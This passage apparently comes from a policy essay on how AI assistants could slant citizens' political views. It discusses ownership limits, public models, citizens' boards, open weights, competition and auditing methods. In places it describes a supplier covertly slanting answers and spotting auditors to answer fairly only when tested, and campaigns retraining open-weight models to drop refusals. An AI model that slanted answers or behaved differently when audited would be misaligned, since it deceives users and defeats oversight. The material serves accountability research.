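|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
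| Cara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member of a group can be consistent while the majority accepts two statements and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Nobody could then use the majority's judgments as a standard for challenging the assistant, because they would support both sides of the complaint. Pettit uses this problem to argue against government by referendum. A panel that meets and gives written reasons can notice the contradiction and fix it, which a million people voting on their phones can't do.

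### Whether every standard becomes a political fight

McKenna raises an objection that applies no matter who writes the standard. Suppose everyone agreed that AI persuasion is acceptable only if it argues for true claims, uses sound arguments, exposes people to a balance of views and has no malicious purpose. They would still disagree about whether a particular system met these conditions, because they disagree about what is true and what is balanced.

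In McKenna's vaccine example, people who doubt the vaccine may also campaign against the health officials' chatbots. As such cases accumulate, people come to distrust the technology itself, and it becomes another subject of dispute.

The same could happen to the panel in the city. If it orders equal space, landlords may say it has hidden the weight of the evidence, and if it accepts three to one, tenants will say it works for the landlords. People who want the city to build public housing will object that the argument never had just two sides. The panel would also be worth capturing, since one ruling could change what everyone hears. The US government's neutrality rule for models gives a one-sided example of ideological dogma, which suggests how a standard can become partisan from the start.

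Pettit's account of fair procedure offers a partial answer. He expects people to agree on which considerations are relevant, but not on how much each one weighs. When those considerations don't settle a question, people can still agree on a fair way to decide it, such as a majority vote, an impartial umpire or a lottery. Pettit cites evidence collected by Tom Tyler and his associates that people tend to accept a ruling if they think the process was impartial, whether or not they like the result. The landlords could then lose and still accept the panel. But this depends on trust, and in a bitterly divided city each side may judge the panel's impartiality by its rulings.

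Steingrüber and Baum raise the deeper difficulty that any democratic procedure assumes values, such as equal votes, that some people may reasonably reject. This difficulty seems less serious in practice because courts and elections face it too. If the city rejected every procedure for this reason, the supplier would keep deciding by its own procedure.

The panel could also choose standards that require less agreement. For instance, it could insist that the assistant write equally good letters for both campaigns, without deciding which campaign was right. Priya's open question is harder, but the panel could ask the supplier to justify the ratio with a rule it also applies to other topics. If the supplier says it follows the balance of opinion among economists, the panel can check whether it does so on topics where most economists disagree with the landlords.

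Citizens could ask a language model to find a standard that everyone could accept, but the model's controller could then influence the standard used to judge its own assistant. Researchers have used GPT-4 to write statements that represent a group's views. In one such study, 84% of participants said that their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, think models can help people inform themselves and organise, but shouldn't replace fair and transparent procedures where people disagree deeply.

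McKenna is probably right that no standard would end the argument, and we should be suspicious of anyone who promises that a panel will make assistants neutral. But the supplier already makes a political decision in private when it sets the ratio. Civic republicans can accept a noisy public dispute over it as long as the losing side can be heard and try again.

### When the majority sets the standard

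People who lose a vote on what the assistant says may not get a real chance to try again. Suppose 70% of the city's households own their homes and 30% rent. If the panel follows the majority, it could order the three-to-one ratio itself, and tenants would then be subject to their neighbours' power instead of the supplier's. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that simple majority rule can leave members of a persistent minority with less power even though their votes count equally. An essay on Pettit from the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, calls this the "sticky minority" problem. It is especially serious when the vote is about what people will hear, because a slanted assistant would make it harder for the minority to persuade others before the next vote.

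Pettit's handout recommends that changes to the basic rules of government require support from well over half the people, drawn from groups with conflicting interests. A similar rule for changes to the assistant might require the support of most tenants and most homeowners. Neither group could then impose a slant alone, but either could block a reform. If the assistant already favoured homeowners, they could keep it that way by voting against any change.

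The rule for what happens when the groups can't agree therefore matters as much as how they vote. The law might require the assistant to give both sides equal space, or to tell users which way it leans, until the groups agree. Legislators would have to choose this fallback, and it would be harder for them to rig if they chose it before anyone knew which side the next model would favour. Pettit would also appoint qualified people to some public bodies instead of electing them, since a member who needed homeowners' votes would have a reason to side with homeowners.

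Such a rule protects only the groups that somebody thought to include. Lodgers and people who can't yet afford to move to the city may want something different from what either tenants or homeowners want, so they would still need a right to bring their own complaints.

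## Ownership and access proposals

A right to complain leaves the same company in charge of the model. Other proposals would change who owns the most widely used models, or who may use them and on what terms. Republican theorists can judge each proposal by how it would affect the controller's capacity to influence people, discretion to use that capacity, and impunity for using it. Most of the proposals come from debates about newspapers, broadcasting or social media, so they don't always fit an assistant that answers people individually.

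### Limits on concentrated ownership

The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker argued in *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2007) that a democracy should spread media ownership as widely as practical. He saw this as an extension of the principle of one person, one vote, and as a safeguard against owners like Silvio Berlusconi, the television magnate who became Italy's prime minister. Baker valued dispersed ownership regardless of what the owners published. A regulator could therefore act without proving that coverage was slanted, which is an advantage when the slant consists of true statements.

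Some media law limits ownership by audience share. Germany's broadcasting rules have long presumed that a private television company has dominant power over opinion once its channels account for 30% of viewing over a year. The company then can't acquire more channels, and it has to sell some holdings or take steps such as giving airtime to independent producers. Patberg (2025), in *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?*, mentions a suggestion that lawmakers treat Germany's post-war broadcasting law as an example for social media.

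Ordinary antitrust law has the narrower aim of protecting competition in markets, and Baker thought it could miss mergers that concentrate influence over the public without raising prices. It can still keep markets open to new AI assistants. In September 2025, after finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, a US judge barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the order does not govern how Gemini answers questions.

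Suppose a regulator went further and split the assistant in the earlier example, which four million voters used, among four companies with a million users each. With a stealth effect of 1 pp, each company could move 10,000 votes, compared with 40,000 for the original company. Their effects would cancel out if two companies pushed voters toward each side, but the four would still move 40,000 votes if they all pushed the same way.

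Breaking up a supplier reduces any one company's ability to sway a vote, which protects the public as a whole more than it protects individual users. Maria's new supplier can still slant its answers to her at will, and she is no more likely to notice.

In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* (2024), Aytac objects that splitting up a social network destroys much of its value, because people join it to reach as many others as possible. This objection hardly applies to assistants, since Maria doesn't need her neighbours to use the same one. But Aytac also points out that private owners would still run the smaller companies, and the same is true of assistants.

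A limit on concentration would also have to count models rather than apps. The Swiss web agency Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot about the city of Zurich, on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Someone who checked its answers against ChatGPT would be relying on an OpenAI model both times, even though they would seem to be consulting two assistants.

### Publicly owned models

Patberg sorts the proposals for social media into three groups. Governments could leave the platforms in private hands and regulate them more strictly. They could pay for public platforms alongside the private ones, as with Hélène Landemore's "Citizenbook", a non-profit version of Facebook that would register every citizen at birth. Or they could break up the private companies and turn their platforms into common property that workers and users run together.

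Switzerland has tried the second approach with a language model. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The centre contributed more than 10 million hours of processor time, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities, provided funding. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site offers versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers publish the model's parameters, training data, code and methods, and the principles they used to shape its behaviour.

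Apertus works, but it isn't yet a serious rival to the leading assistants. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that some early users called it "unusable". By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Version 1.5 had narrowed the gap with its rivals by then but remained weak on key tasks. It also handles images and audio, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*.

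The known uses of Apertus are mostly specialised. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive government documents, and that the Basel news outlet Bajour uses it to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter. Liip offers a version of ZüriCityGPT that runs on Apertus, but only alongside the main version. According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), the developers have also arranged to receive feedback that users choose to share from Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton.

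Download counts are a poor measure of how many people a model reaches, because one person may download it five times and one download may serve thousands of people. In an interview published by the software company ti&m, the Apertus team acknowledged that it can't fully track how people use an open model.

A public model takes no power away from private suppliers as long as people keep using the private models. It mainly gives dissatisfied users an alternative, which makes it a little riskier for a supplier to be caught slanting its answers. Journalists could also compare the public model's answers with those of private assistants. But for people who rely on the public model, a public body becomes the controller.

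### Whether public ownership gives the power to the state

Aytac compares politicians who control the public sphere to a defendant who picks the jury. Politicians have careers to protect and donors to please, and citizens are supposed to use the public sphere to hold them to account. If the finance minister could write a public assistant's system prompt, citizens who asked it about the wealth tax would depend on the minister's goodwill instead of a company's.

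In *Taking the Public Sphere Seriously*, the philosopher Titus Stahl proposes to avoid this by copying European public broadcasters. The institutions that run a country's digital public sphere would be independent of the government, subject to constitutional rules, and open to challenge by citizens.

Germany's experience suggests that this can work, but that it needs a court with the power to enforce a broadcaster's independence. In 2009, politicians on a supervisory body of the public broadcaster ZDF blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief. Five years later, too late to help the editor, the Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and other state representatives could hold no more than a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies.

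Publishing the model adds some protection that a broadcaster doesn't have. A Swiss government that pressured the Apertus team couldn't recall the versions people had already downloaded, and anyone could compare the new answers with the old ones. But most people would probably use the newest version, and a government can punish an independent body by cutting its budget. These weaknesses are a reason to prefer a public model with private rivals to a public monopoly, since critics of a captured model could then use other assistants.

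### Giving citizens a share in control

Companies sometimes consult the public. Meta gathered 6,000 randomly chosen users to discuss rules on cyberbullying in its virtual worlds, according to Fortune (2023). Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, describes a poll that Elon Musk held on Twitter, two months after buying the company, about whether he should step down as its head. More than 17 million people voted, and 57.5% said he should. He stepped down as chief executive the following May but continued to own the company. He chose the question and decided what to do about the result, so the poll gave users influence but no control.

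Aytac wants citizens to have binding powers inside the largest social media and search companies. Each company would have a board of 51 citizens, drawn at random in a way that reflects the population. They would serve three-year terms, with a third of the seats changing hands each year, and receive substantial pay so that people on low incomes could take part. The board could inspect how the company's algorithms work, stop the company from using an existing algorithm, veto a new one, or commission outside experts to build a replacement.

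Random selection is meant to make the boards hard to capture, because nobody can campaign for a seat or seek re-election. The members would need technical help, which could give experts too much influence. Aytac would have each of the country's ten biggest parties appoint one adviser, and would let the members hear rival experts attack one another's claims. The party-adviser rule suits countries with many parties better than the United States. At the start of each term, the board would have to hold a hearing on its priorities, and campaign groups that collected enough signatures could send representatives.

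Aytac limits this proposal to the algorithms that sort posts and search results, but a similar board could oversee an assistant. Supporters of the wealth tax could collect signatures, present their comparison of the assistant's answers, and ask the board to block the instruction to lead with the difficulties. The board would have to explain its decision in public. The company could challenge it in court, but only on limited grounds, such as that the decision violated free speech or that the matter did not affect democratic debate.

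Such a board would remove much of the company's discretion, since an owner could no longer change the answers alone. The board would need to approve important instructions in advance, because an edit made in minutes could be in use for weeks before a hearing ended. The capacity to influence millions of people would remain, but the board's 51 members would share control of it. Aytac admits that 51 people are too few to represent the population accurately. If 55% of the public held some view, a simple random draw of 51 people would produce a majority against it almost a quarter of the time.

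Critics object that voters can't remove the members of such boards. Aytac replies that the boards would take power from companies, which voters can't remove either, rather than from an elected parliament. This is a good answer as long as the boards' remit stays narrow. Courts and yearly turnover would give members less impunity than an owner has, but citizens still couldn't vote on who served.

The boards would represent all citizens, because the quality of public debate affects everyone. Stahl rejects user co-operatives for the same reason, as they would protect only their members. Aytac's earlier article on social media had suggested representing only a network's users.

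### Equal access and a duty to argue either side

Another approach would leave ownership unchanged and regulate the terms of access to a model. Under US broadcasting law, a station that gives or sells airtime to one candidate must generally offer rival candidates the same opportunity. A similar law for AI might require suppliers to offer every campaign the same model at the same price.

In the rent-control campaign, this rule would stop the landlords from using a stronger model than the tenants could get, though the tenants still might not be able to afford to run it as often as the landlords. But the rule would do little to limit the supplier's own power, because it covers only how the supplier treats customers relative to one another. The landlord in the valley could charge every tenant the same rent and still evict any of them. Likewise, the supplier could withdraw its model from all political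 campaigns a week before the vote. This would treat both sides equally but harm the tenants more, because they have no paid staff to take over.

If an AI supplier had a duty to argue any lawful position, it couldn't write a letter for landlords and refuse to write one for their tenants. English barristers have a comparable duty, the cab-rank rule, which generally requires them to accept suitable cases in their field whatever they think of the client. Telephone companies have to carry calls regardless of the callers' opinions, and in 2021 Justice Clarence Thomas of the US Supreme Court suggested that lawmakers might be able to regulate some digital platforms in a similar way.

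The assistant could still write the tenants a worse letter. A judge and an opposing barrister would notice if a barrister argued poorly for a client, but the tenants may have nothing to compare their letter with. A regulator could ask independent readers to rate letters for both sides without telling them which supplier wrote them. Even then, a duty to argue for either side would help only people who ask for an argument. It would not help someone who asks whether the wealth tax is a good idea, because they have given the assistant no position to argue.

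The duty also has drawbacks. It would make suppliers produce persuasive material for racist causes wherever those causes are lawful, and it would stop a trade union from offering an assistant that argues only for workers. A sensible version would probably apply only to general-purpose assistants with millions of users and exempt small suppliers that openly state their political position.

### Open-weight models

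When a supplier publishes a model's weights, or parameters, it gives up the power to change or withdraw the copies that other people hold. A tenants' association that downloads a model in September can use the same version just before a November vote. It can also write its own system prompt and try to train away any slant it finds. Publishing the weights removes the supplier's discretion more completely than any of the access rules do.

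The supplier still chooses how to train the original model and what to change in the next version. Outsiders can't tell from the parameters alone why a model leans one way politically. They have a better chance of finding the cause with a model like Apertus, whose developers also publish its training data and methods. Many suppliers of open-weight models keep this information secret.

Most people also can't run a large model themselves. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, the larger version of Apertus takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary laptop, and the smaller version takes up about 16. Most users will therefore rely on someone else to run the model, and that operator can add a system prompt and choose the search settings. Open weights let many companies offer the same model without paying to train it, but each becomes a controller.

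Releasing model weights openly makes some problems worse. A campaign can train its own copy to be more persuasive and to stop refusing requests, and nobody can switch that copy off. This needn't cost much, since even small open-weight models can persuade well. A law against false statements would also be harder to enforce against thousands of anonymous operators than against five large companies.

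Republicans may still think open weights are worth the trade-off. Someone with a persuasive copy of a model has to find an audience, whereas a popular assistant's users come to it with questions. Open weights therefore add many controllers who each have little reach, while giving people some independence from the few who have a lot. The trade-off looks worse where fraud or foreign propaganda is a greater danger than the power of suppliers.

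### Freedom to switch

The political theorist Robert S. Taylor argued in *Exit Left* (2017) that republicans should care about people's ability to leave as well as their ability to complain. An employee who can easily find another job has less reason to fear her boss. Similarly, a user who can easily switch assistants has less reason to put up with a slanted one.

European data protection law already gives people a right to receive the data they have provided to a company in a form that computers can read, and to pass it on to another company. Patberg presents this right as a possible first step towards what Roberta Fischli calls a "data-owning democracy", in which citizens could pool their data for shared purposes. Maria could use it to give a new assistant her old conversations. The right probably doesn't cover conclusions that the old assistant drew about her, such as a note that she worries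 about rising prices.

Importing years of Maria's conversations into a new assistant could also tilt its answers towards her existing views from the first day. The Princeton study found that memory tilted answers slightly towards the user's own party.

Leaving an assistant is already fairly easy, and portability would make it easier. That would weaken the supplier's impunity, but only where users notice a slant. Users who switch would still be under the power of whichever supplier they chose, and the freedom to switch protects them only if suppliers compete to treat them well.

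### Whether competing models are protection enough

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found in *Competition in Persuasion* that competition between persuaders can leave an audience better or worse informed, depending on what each persuader is able to reveal. Their model, like the earlier one with a single persuader, assumes that persuaders choose what the audience will find out before they know the answer themselves.

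They identified a condition under which competition never leaves the audience with less information than collusion would, whatever each persuader wants. Each persuader must be able to bring about any more informative result on its own, whatever the others reveal. Persuaders can add to what their rivals reveal but can't remove any of it, so a situation isn't stable if even one of them would gain by revealing more.

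In the earlier example of the tax breaks, 30 of the 100 proposals would work, and a company that favoured them could get a citizen to back 60. A rival company that wanted the citizen to reject every tax break would gain by exposing useless proposals among the 60. One company or the other will always gain by revealing more until the citizen knows exactly which proposals work.

| Whom the citizen listens to | Proposals backed | Correct decisions |
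|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 70 |
| Only the company in favour | 60 | 70 |
| Only the company against | 0 | 70 |
| Both companies | 30 | 100 |
| Two companies that are both in favour | Up to 60 | As few as 70 |

The company that opposes the proposals gains nothing by speaking to a citizen who hears from nobody else, because that citizen already rejects every proposal. Competition forces both companies to be informative only when the same citizen hears them both.

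This limitation is serious if people consult only one assistant. Suppose that, out of habit, half the citizens use only the assistant that favours tax breaks and the other half use only its rival. The first group backs 60 proposals and the second backs none. The average is 30, the number fully informed citizens would back, so the market as a whole would look balanced. Yet every citizen gets 70 decisions right, no more than they would without assistants. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition fails here because neither company can add to what the other's users know.

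People don't have to consult every assistant if they can tell which one informs them best. In the example, each company could attract its rival's users by giving slightly more informative reports, and this competition would end with full information. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a similar result for people who try several assistants and then use only the best. The result requires the user's interests to be close to a weighted average of the suppliers' interests, but no single supplier has to share them.

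In their example, a doctor asks AI models which drug to prescribe. Each model belongs to a drug company, which wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. A sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so these biases cancel out and the average of the companies' interests matches the doctor's. Anything that makes the doctor better off must then also make at least one company better off, because an average can't rise unless something in it rises. That company has a reason to give the doctor the better advice.

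Collina and colleagues also found some evidence that a mixture of models can represent people better than any one model does. They asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, then under 100 rewordings of it. The best weighted combination of the reworded versions came closer to the original judgments than any single version did. A combination of models also came closer to people's answers in opinion surveys. These results support the idea behind their condition, although a combination that comes closer may still be far off.

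The other assumptions are harder to meet on political questions. One is that the user knows how each assistant behaves and can work out how well it would serve her. A doctor can see which patients recover, but a voter may never find out whether opposing the wealth tax was a mistake, and so can't choose an assistant by its results. Another is that suppliers stick to the behaviour they offered. A real supplier can be fair while it attracts users, then change its system prompt once it has them.

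*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses a market in which similar persuaders each reveal information about the quality of their own proposal, hoping the audience will choose it. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but they reveal everything only as that number approaches infinity. If AI assistants compete in a similar way, four or five of them might still withhold a good deal of information.

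Rival models that share a slant are a harder problem, because adding more such models won't help. Suppose every drug company wanted doctors to prescribe more drugs of any kind. The average of their interests would favour prescribing too much, and no combination of their models would represent the interests of a patient who only needed rest. Similarly, in the last row of the table, two companies that both want support for tax breaks have no reason to expose each other's useless proposals. Gentzkow and Kamenica's guarantee still holds, but it doesn't help here, because the companies would have done the same if they had colluded.

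Models from different suppliers are likely to share slants because suppliers train them on much of the same text, their assistants often search the same websites, and many suppliers want the same government contracts. In the Washington Post's tests on 29 sensitive issues, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic both leaned left when they leaned at all. Suppliers can also share interests. Many of the people who own or run the largest suppliers are rich enough that a wealth tax would apply to them, so they could all prefer answers that begin with the tax's difficulties without conspiring.

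A market therefore protects citizens better when its suppliers have different interests. Splitting one company into four, each with the same kind of owner, adds competitors but may not add a different interest. A public model, a trade union's assistant or an open-weight model run by a university might do more, even with fewer users, because the people who control it have less reason to leave out the same facts as those companies. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) similarly proposes checks and balances among people, states and companies, but counts advanced AI systems as a fourth power. However, an AI system can't do much to check a supplier that can rewrite it overnight.

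## Auditing, disclosure and legal limits

Rival assistants, citizens' boards and public models can restrain a slant only after somebody has found it. Fact-checkers probably won't find a slant made of true statements, because it shows up only when someone compares many answers. Checking accuracy isn't enough even for simple questions. Before the 2026 midterms, States United's *AI and Elections* found that AI platforms were becoming more accurate, but that ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to voters' common questions.

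### What an audit has to measure

An auditor who suspected the wealth-tax assistant would need several kinds of evidence:

- how often its answers mention each consideration on a list that both sides helped to write
- which considerations come first, and how much space each one gets
- which requests it refuses, and how well it helps each side with the rest
- what it searches for, and which sources it reads and cites
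- what users believe afterwards
- which instructions or training produced the answers

Outsiders can measure most of this by asking the assistant questions. Finding out what users believe takes an experiment, and only the supplier's records show what instructions it gave the model.

Auditors also need a baseline for judging the results. If three quarters of the assistant's points oppose the tax, the company can say that three quarters of the evidence does too, and people disagree about what balance requires. Auditors can partly avoid this dispute by changing one thing that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's political party, and checking whether the answer changes.

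An audit's findings depend heavily on how auditors ask the question. The research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface, which doesn't show what people see in ChatGPT. Forcing a choice can expose a lean that ordinary users would rarely see stated, but it doesn't measure how much that lean affects ordinary answers.

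Auditors should check a model's searches separately. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models looked for, found and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races, and reported that Claude relied on Wikipedia. Auditors should also report results for each topic, since an assistant that leans left on rent control and right on the wealth tax may look neutral on average.

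### The Princeton audit

The Princeton study of ChatGPT's memory shows how a self-comparison works. The researchers, from the Algorithms+Elections Project, wanted to see what voters see, so they avoided the developer interface, which lacks the product's standing instructions and memory. Instead, 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that sent questions through the users' own accounts. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) had already examined how ChatGPT's guesses about a user's politics affect its answers, but with invented users.

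Some questions were factual, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption or what happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron. Others were requests for a judgement, such as how tariffs had affected the country, or for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide anything private.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without it would prove little. The researchers therefore collected two of each, to measure how much answers differ by chance. For example, if two answers written without memory typically differ by 0.50 SD in partisan slant, and an answer with memory differs from one without it by 0.62 SD, memory accounts for the extra 0.12 SD.

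The researchers found an extra difference of 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. If memory had no effect, a result this large would turn up less than once in 1,000 such studies. The 0.12 SD figure counts movement in either direction. The average shift towards the user's own party, 0.10 SD, is less certain but would still turn up by chance less than once in 20 studies.

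These averages include some large changes. With memory off, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer that the judges rated −1.5, which favours the Democrats. With memory on, the rating was 0. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, turning memory on moved the rating from 0 to −3, and the answer with memory on recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found two outright recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Memory affected answers about news the most. It also made answers 3% shorter and slightly less likely to cite government websites, according to a passage from the Algorithms+Elections Project that Nieman Lab quoted.

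This preliminary analysis covers one product over four days. The judges were Anthropic and OpenAI models, which might misplace the centre in the same way. That matters less than it seems, because each judge rated the answers with and without memory together.

A more serious limitation is that the method can't detect a slant present in both sets of answers. If OpenAI had ordered ChatGPT to favour one party in every conversation, answers with and without memory would lean by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other would cancel the slant out. The audit is good evidence about the effect of memory, but it could have missed the kind of slant that the wealth-tax company ordered.

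### How many answers it takes

The Princeton study could also be small because it compared each user's answers with one another, which removed much of the variation between users and questions. Auditors can't always make this comparison. To find out whether an assistant's answers about the wealth tax changed last month, they may have only some people's answers from before the suspected change and other people's from after it.

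The number of answers needed in each of two independent groups is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *d* is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that when there is no real difference, the auditor will wrongly report one only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the auditor will detect a real difference of size *d* four times out of five. For a difference of 0.1 SD, about the size of the Princeton effect:

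n = 2 × 7.85 / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The auditor needs about 1,570 answers in each group, or 3,140 altogether. Because *d* is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many answers. A tenants' association with 100 answers in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more.

These figures assume that the answers are independent. An auditor who collects ten answers to each of 157 questions would learn less than one who collects 1,570 unrelated answers. An auditor who checks 100 topics at the 5% level should also expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed.

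A single audit also goes out of date. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for asking models the same questions every day or week, because suppliers change their models often and nobody can find out later how an earlier version would have answered. Their weekly system, AI Watchman, found that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion in September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later, so an audit in October would have missed the change. Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know what caused it.

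They recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. Asking 100 questions 20 times a week on five assistants would produce 520,000 answers a year. A well-funded university can manage this. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a project that collected more than 16 million answers from 12 models in the four months before the 2024 US election. Real accounts are much harder to get. If each person supplied one answer, each of the two groups in the example would need about ten times as many people as the whole Princeton study.

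The supplier, by contrast, already has millions of conversations and could detect a slant of 0.1 SD almost immediately. It could also work out how small a slant must be for outsiders to miss it, and it might recognise the auditors. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and a dishonest supplier could similarly give balanced answers to any account that asked the same question 20 times. Auditors who use volunteers' ordinary accounts are harder to spot.

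### Comparing a model with citizens who deliberate

Even a perfect measurement of slant wouldn't show whether an assistant left its users better or worse informed. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a model by whether it changes people's minds the way careful discussion with other citizens does.

Their standard is the deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If average support rises for one tax proposal and falls for another after deliberation, a model does well when conversations with it move support in the same directions. People who disagree about the proposals might still accept this as a fair test.

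Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans rate the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talk to one of six models, and rate the proposals again. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with a model instructed to act as a discussion partner. The rest talked to a model about travel.

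About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Across proposals, the average changes in opinion correlated positively with those in the deliberative polls, for both US political issues (p = 0.02) and AI chatbot policy (p = 0.01). The conversations about travel didn't show this pattern, so merely talking to a chatbot doesn't explain the result. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some much more than others.

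This is encouraging for anyone who thinks assistants can help citizens form better views. But deliberation also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on the 10-point scale, while the conversations with models did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

The researchers also acknowledge several weaknesses in the standard. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, all the participants were American, and polls go out of date. They left out immigration, for instance, because the relevant facts had changed. A model might also inform people better than a deliberative poll does, in which case a departure from the poll's result would be an improvement.

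The main weakness of using one correlation to detect a controller's slant is that it summarises many proposals. A company that wanted to defeat one tax could push against that proposal and leave the other 64 alone, and the correlation would hardly change. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences individually, especially those that would benefit the model's maker. They also tested the models in their own chat interface, so without the instructions that suppliers add in their own apps.

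### What disclosure reveals and misses

Auditors would have an easier job if suppliers told them more. Each kind of disclosure covers only part of what they need.

| What the supplier discloses | What outsiders learn | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Written orders about what to argue or stress | Slant from post-training, search or memory |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | The standard the supplier says it follows | Whether the model follows it |
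| A dated log of changes | When to compare answers before and after | Changes the supplier leaves out |
| Usage data | What people ask and what they are told | Why the answers lean |

A duty to publish system prompts would probably deter a supplier from instructing its model to begin answers about a tax with the effects on investment, because the instruction would be embarrassing if made public. But the supplier could get the same result by telling human raters to prefer answers that begin that way. The duty would therefore also have to cover the instructions for raters, the search settings, and the prompts that other businesses write when they build on the model.

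Publishing an instruction also doesn't fully undo its effect. In the earlier example of 100 tax breaks, a citizen who knew exactly how the company chose its reports still backed 60 tax breaks, when only 30 would work. Disclosure keeps the citizen from backing all 100, but only if the citizen reads and understands it.

Auditors have something definite to test when suppliers publish behaviour rules. If a supplier promises not to use selective emphasis, a tenants' association can show that the supplier broke its rule without having to prove that the rule is the right one. A log of changes to models and system prompts would also make monitoring more useful. Metaxa and Engler report that suppliers are inconsistent about disclosing changes to system prompts and may retrain models without announcing it. With a reliable log, they could have checked whether OpenAI changed anything in the week when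 GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion.

With usage data, auditors could see which questions people actually ask. Some of this data is already for sale. Evertune, a marketing firm, draws on more than 150 million real conversations. Its *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* estimated that people sent about 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats in August 2026. The Princeton researchers, by contrast, had to recruit their 160 users one by one. But conversations with an assistant can reveal a person's politics, health and finances, so wider access would need strict limits on who sees the data and what they may keep.

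Metaxa and Engler doubt that suppliers will disclose much voluntarily, because social media companies restricted researchers' access to data and sometimes took legal action against them. They want legislators to create a safe harbour that legally protects researchers who conduct audits in the public interest.

### European law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Truth is not a complete defence, because the European Commission's guidelines treat misleading information as potentially deceptive. But the ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The guidelines leave lawful persuasion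 outside the ban. Maria would have trouble showing that a few true points about valuation costs impaired her judgement, and even more trouble showing that her vote did someone significant harm.

The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or referendums as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. This category can include systems that persuade accurately, and would probably include a campaign's chatbot. It probably wouldn't include a general-purpose assistant, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose largely by what the supplier says in its documents and advertising. A company that secretly slanted its assistant would be unlikely to disclose that in those materials.

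The EU's rules on general-purpose models come closer to covering truthful persuasion. Suppliers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. A voluntary Code of Practice, which suppliers can follow to show compliance, lists harmful manipulation among these risks. This includes persuasion aimed at large populations, particularly when people can't reasonably detect the influence, so accuracy alone wouldn't exempt a model. However, the supplier carries out the assessment itself, and may focus on what criminals or foreign governments could do with its model rather than on its own editorial preferences. The Code gives citizens no right to challenge the result.

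*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) finds that laws such as the AI Act still focus mostly on harm to individuals and on specific uses. A slant that barely affects any one user but shifts a national vote doesn't fit either category well.

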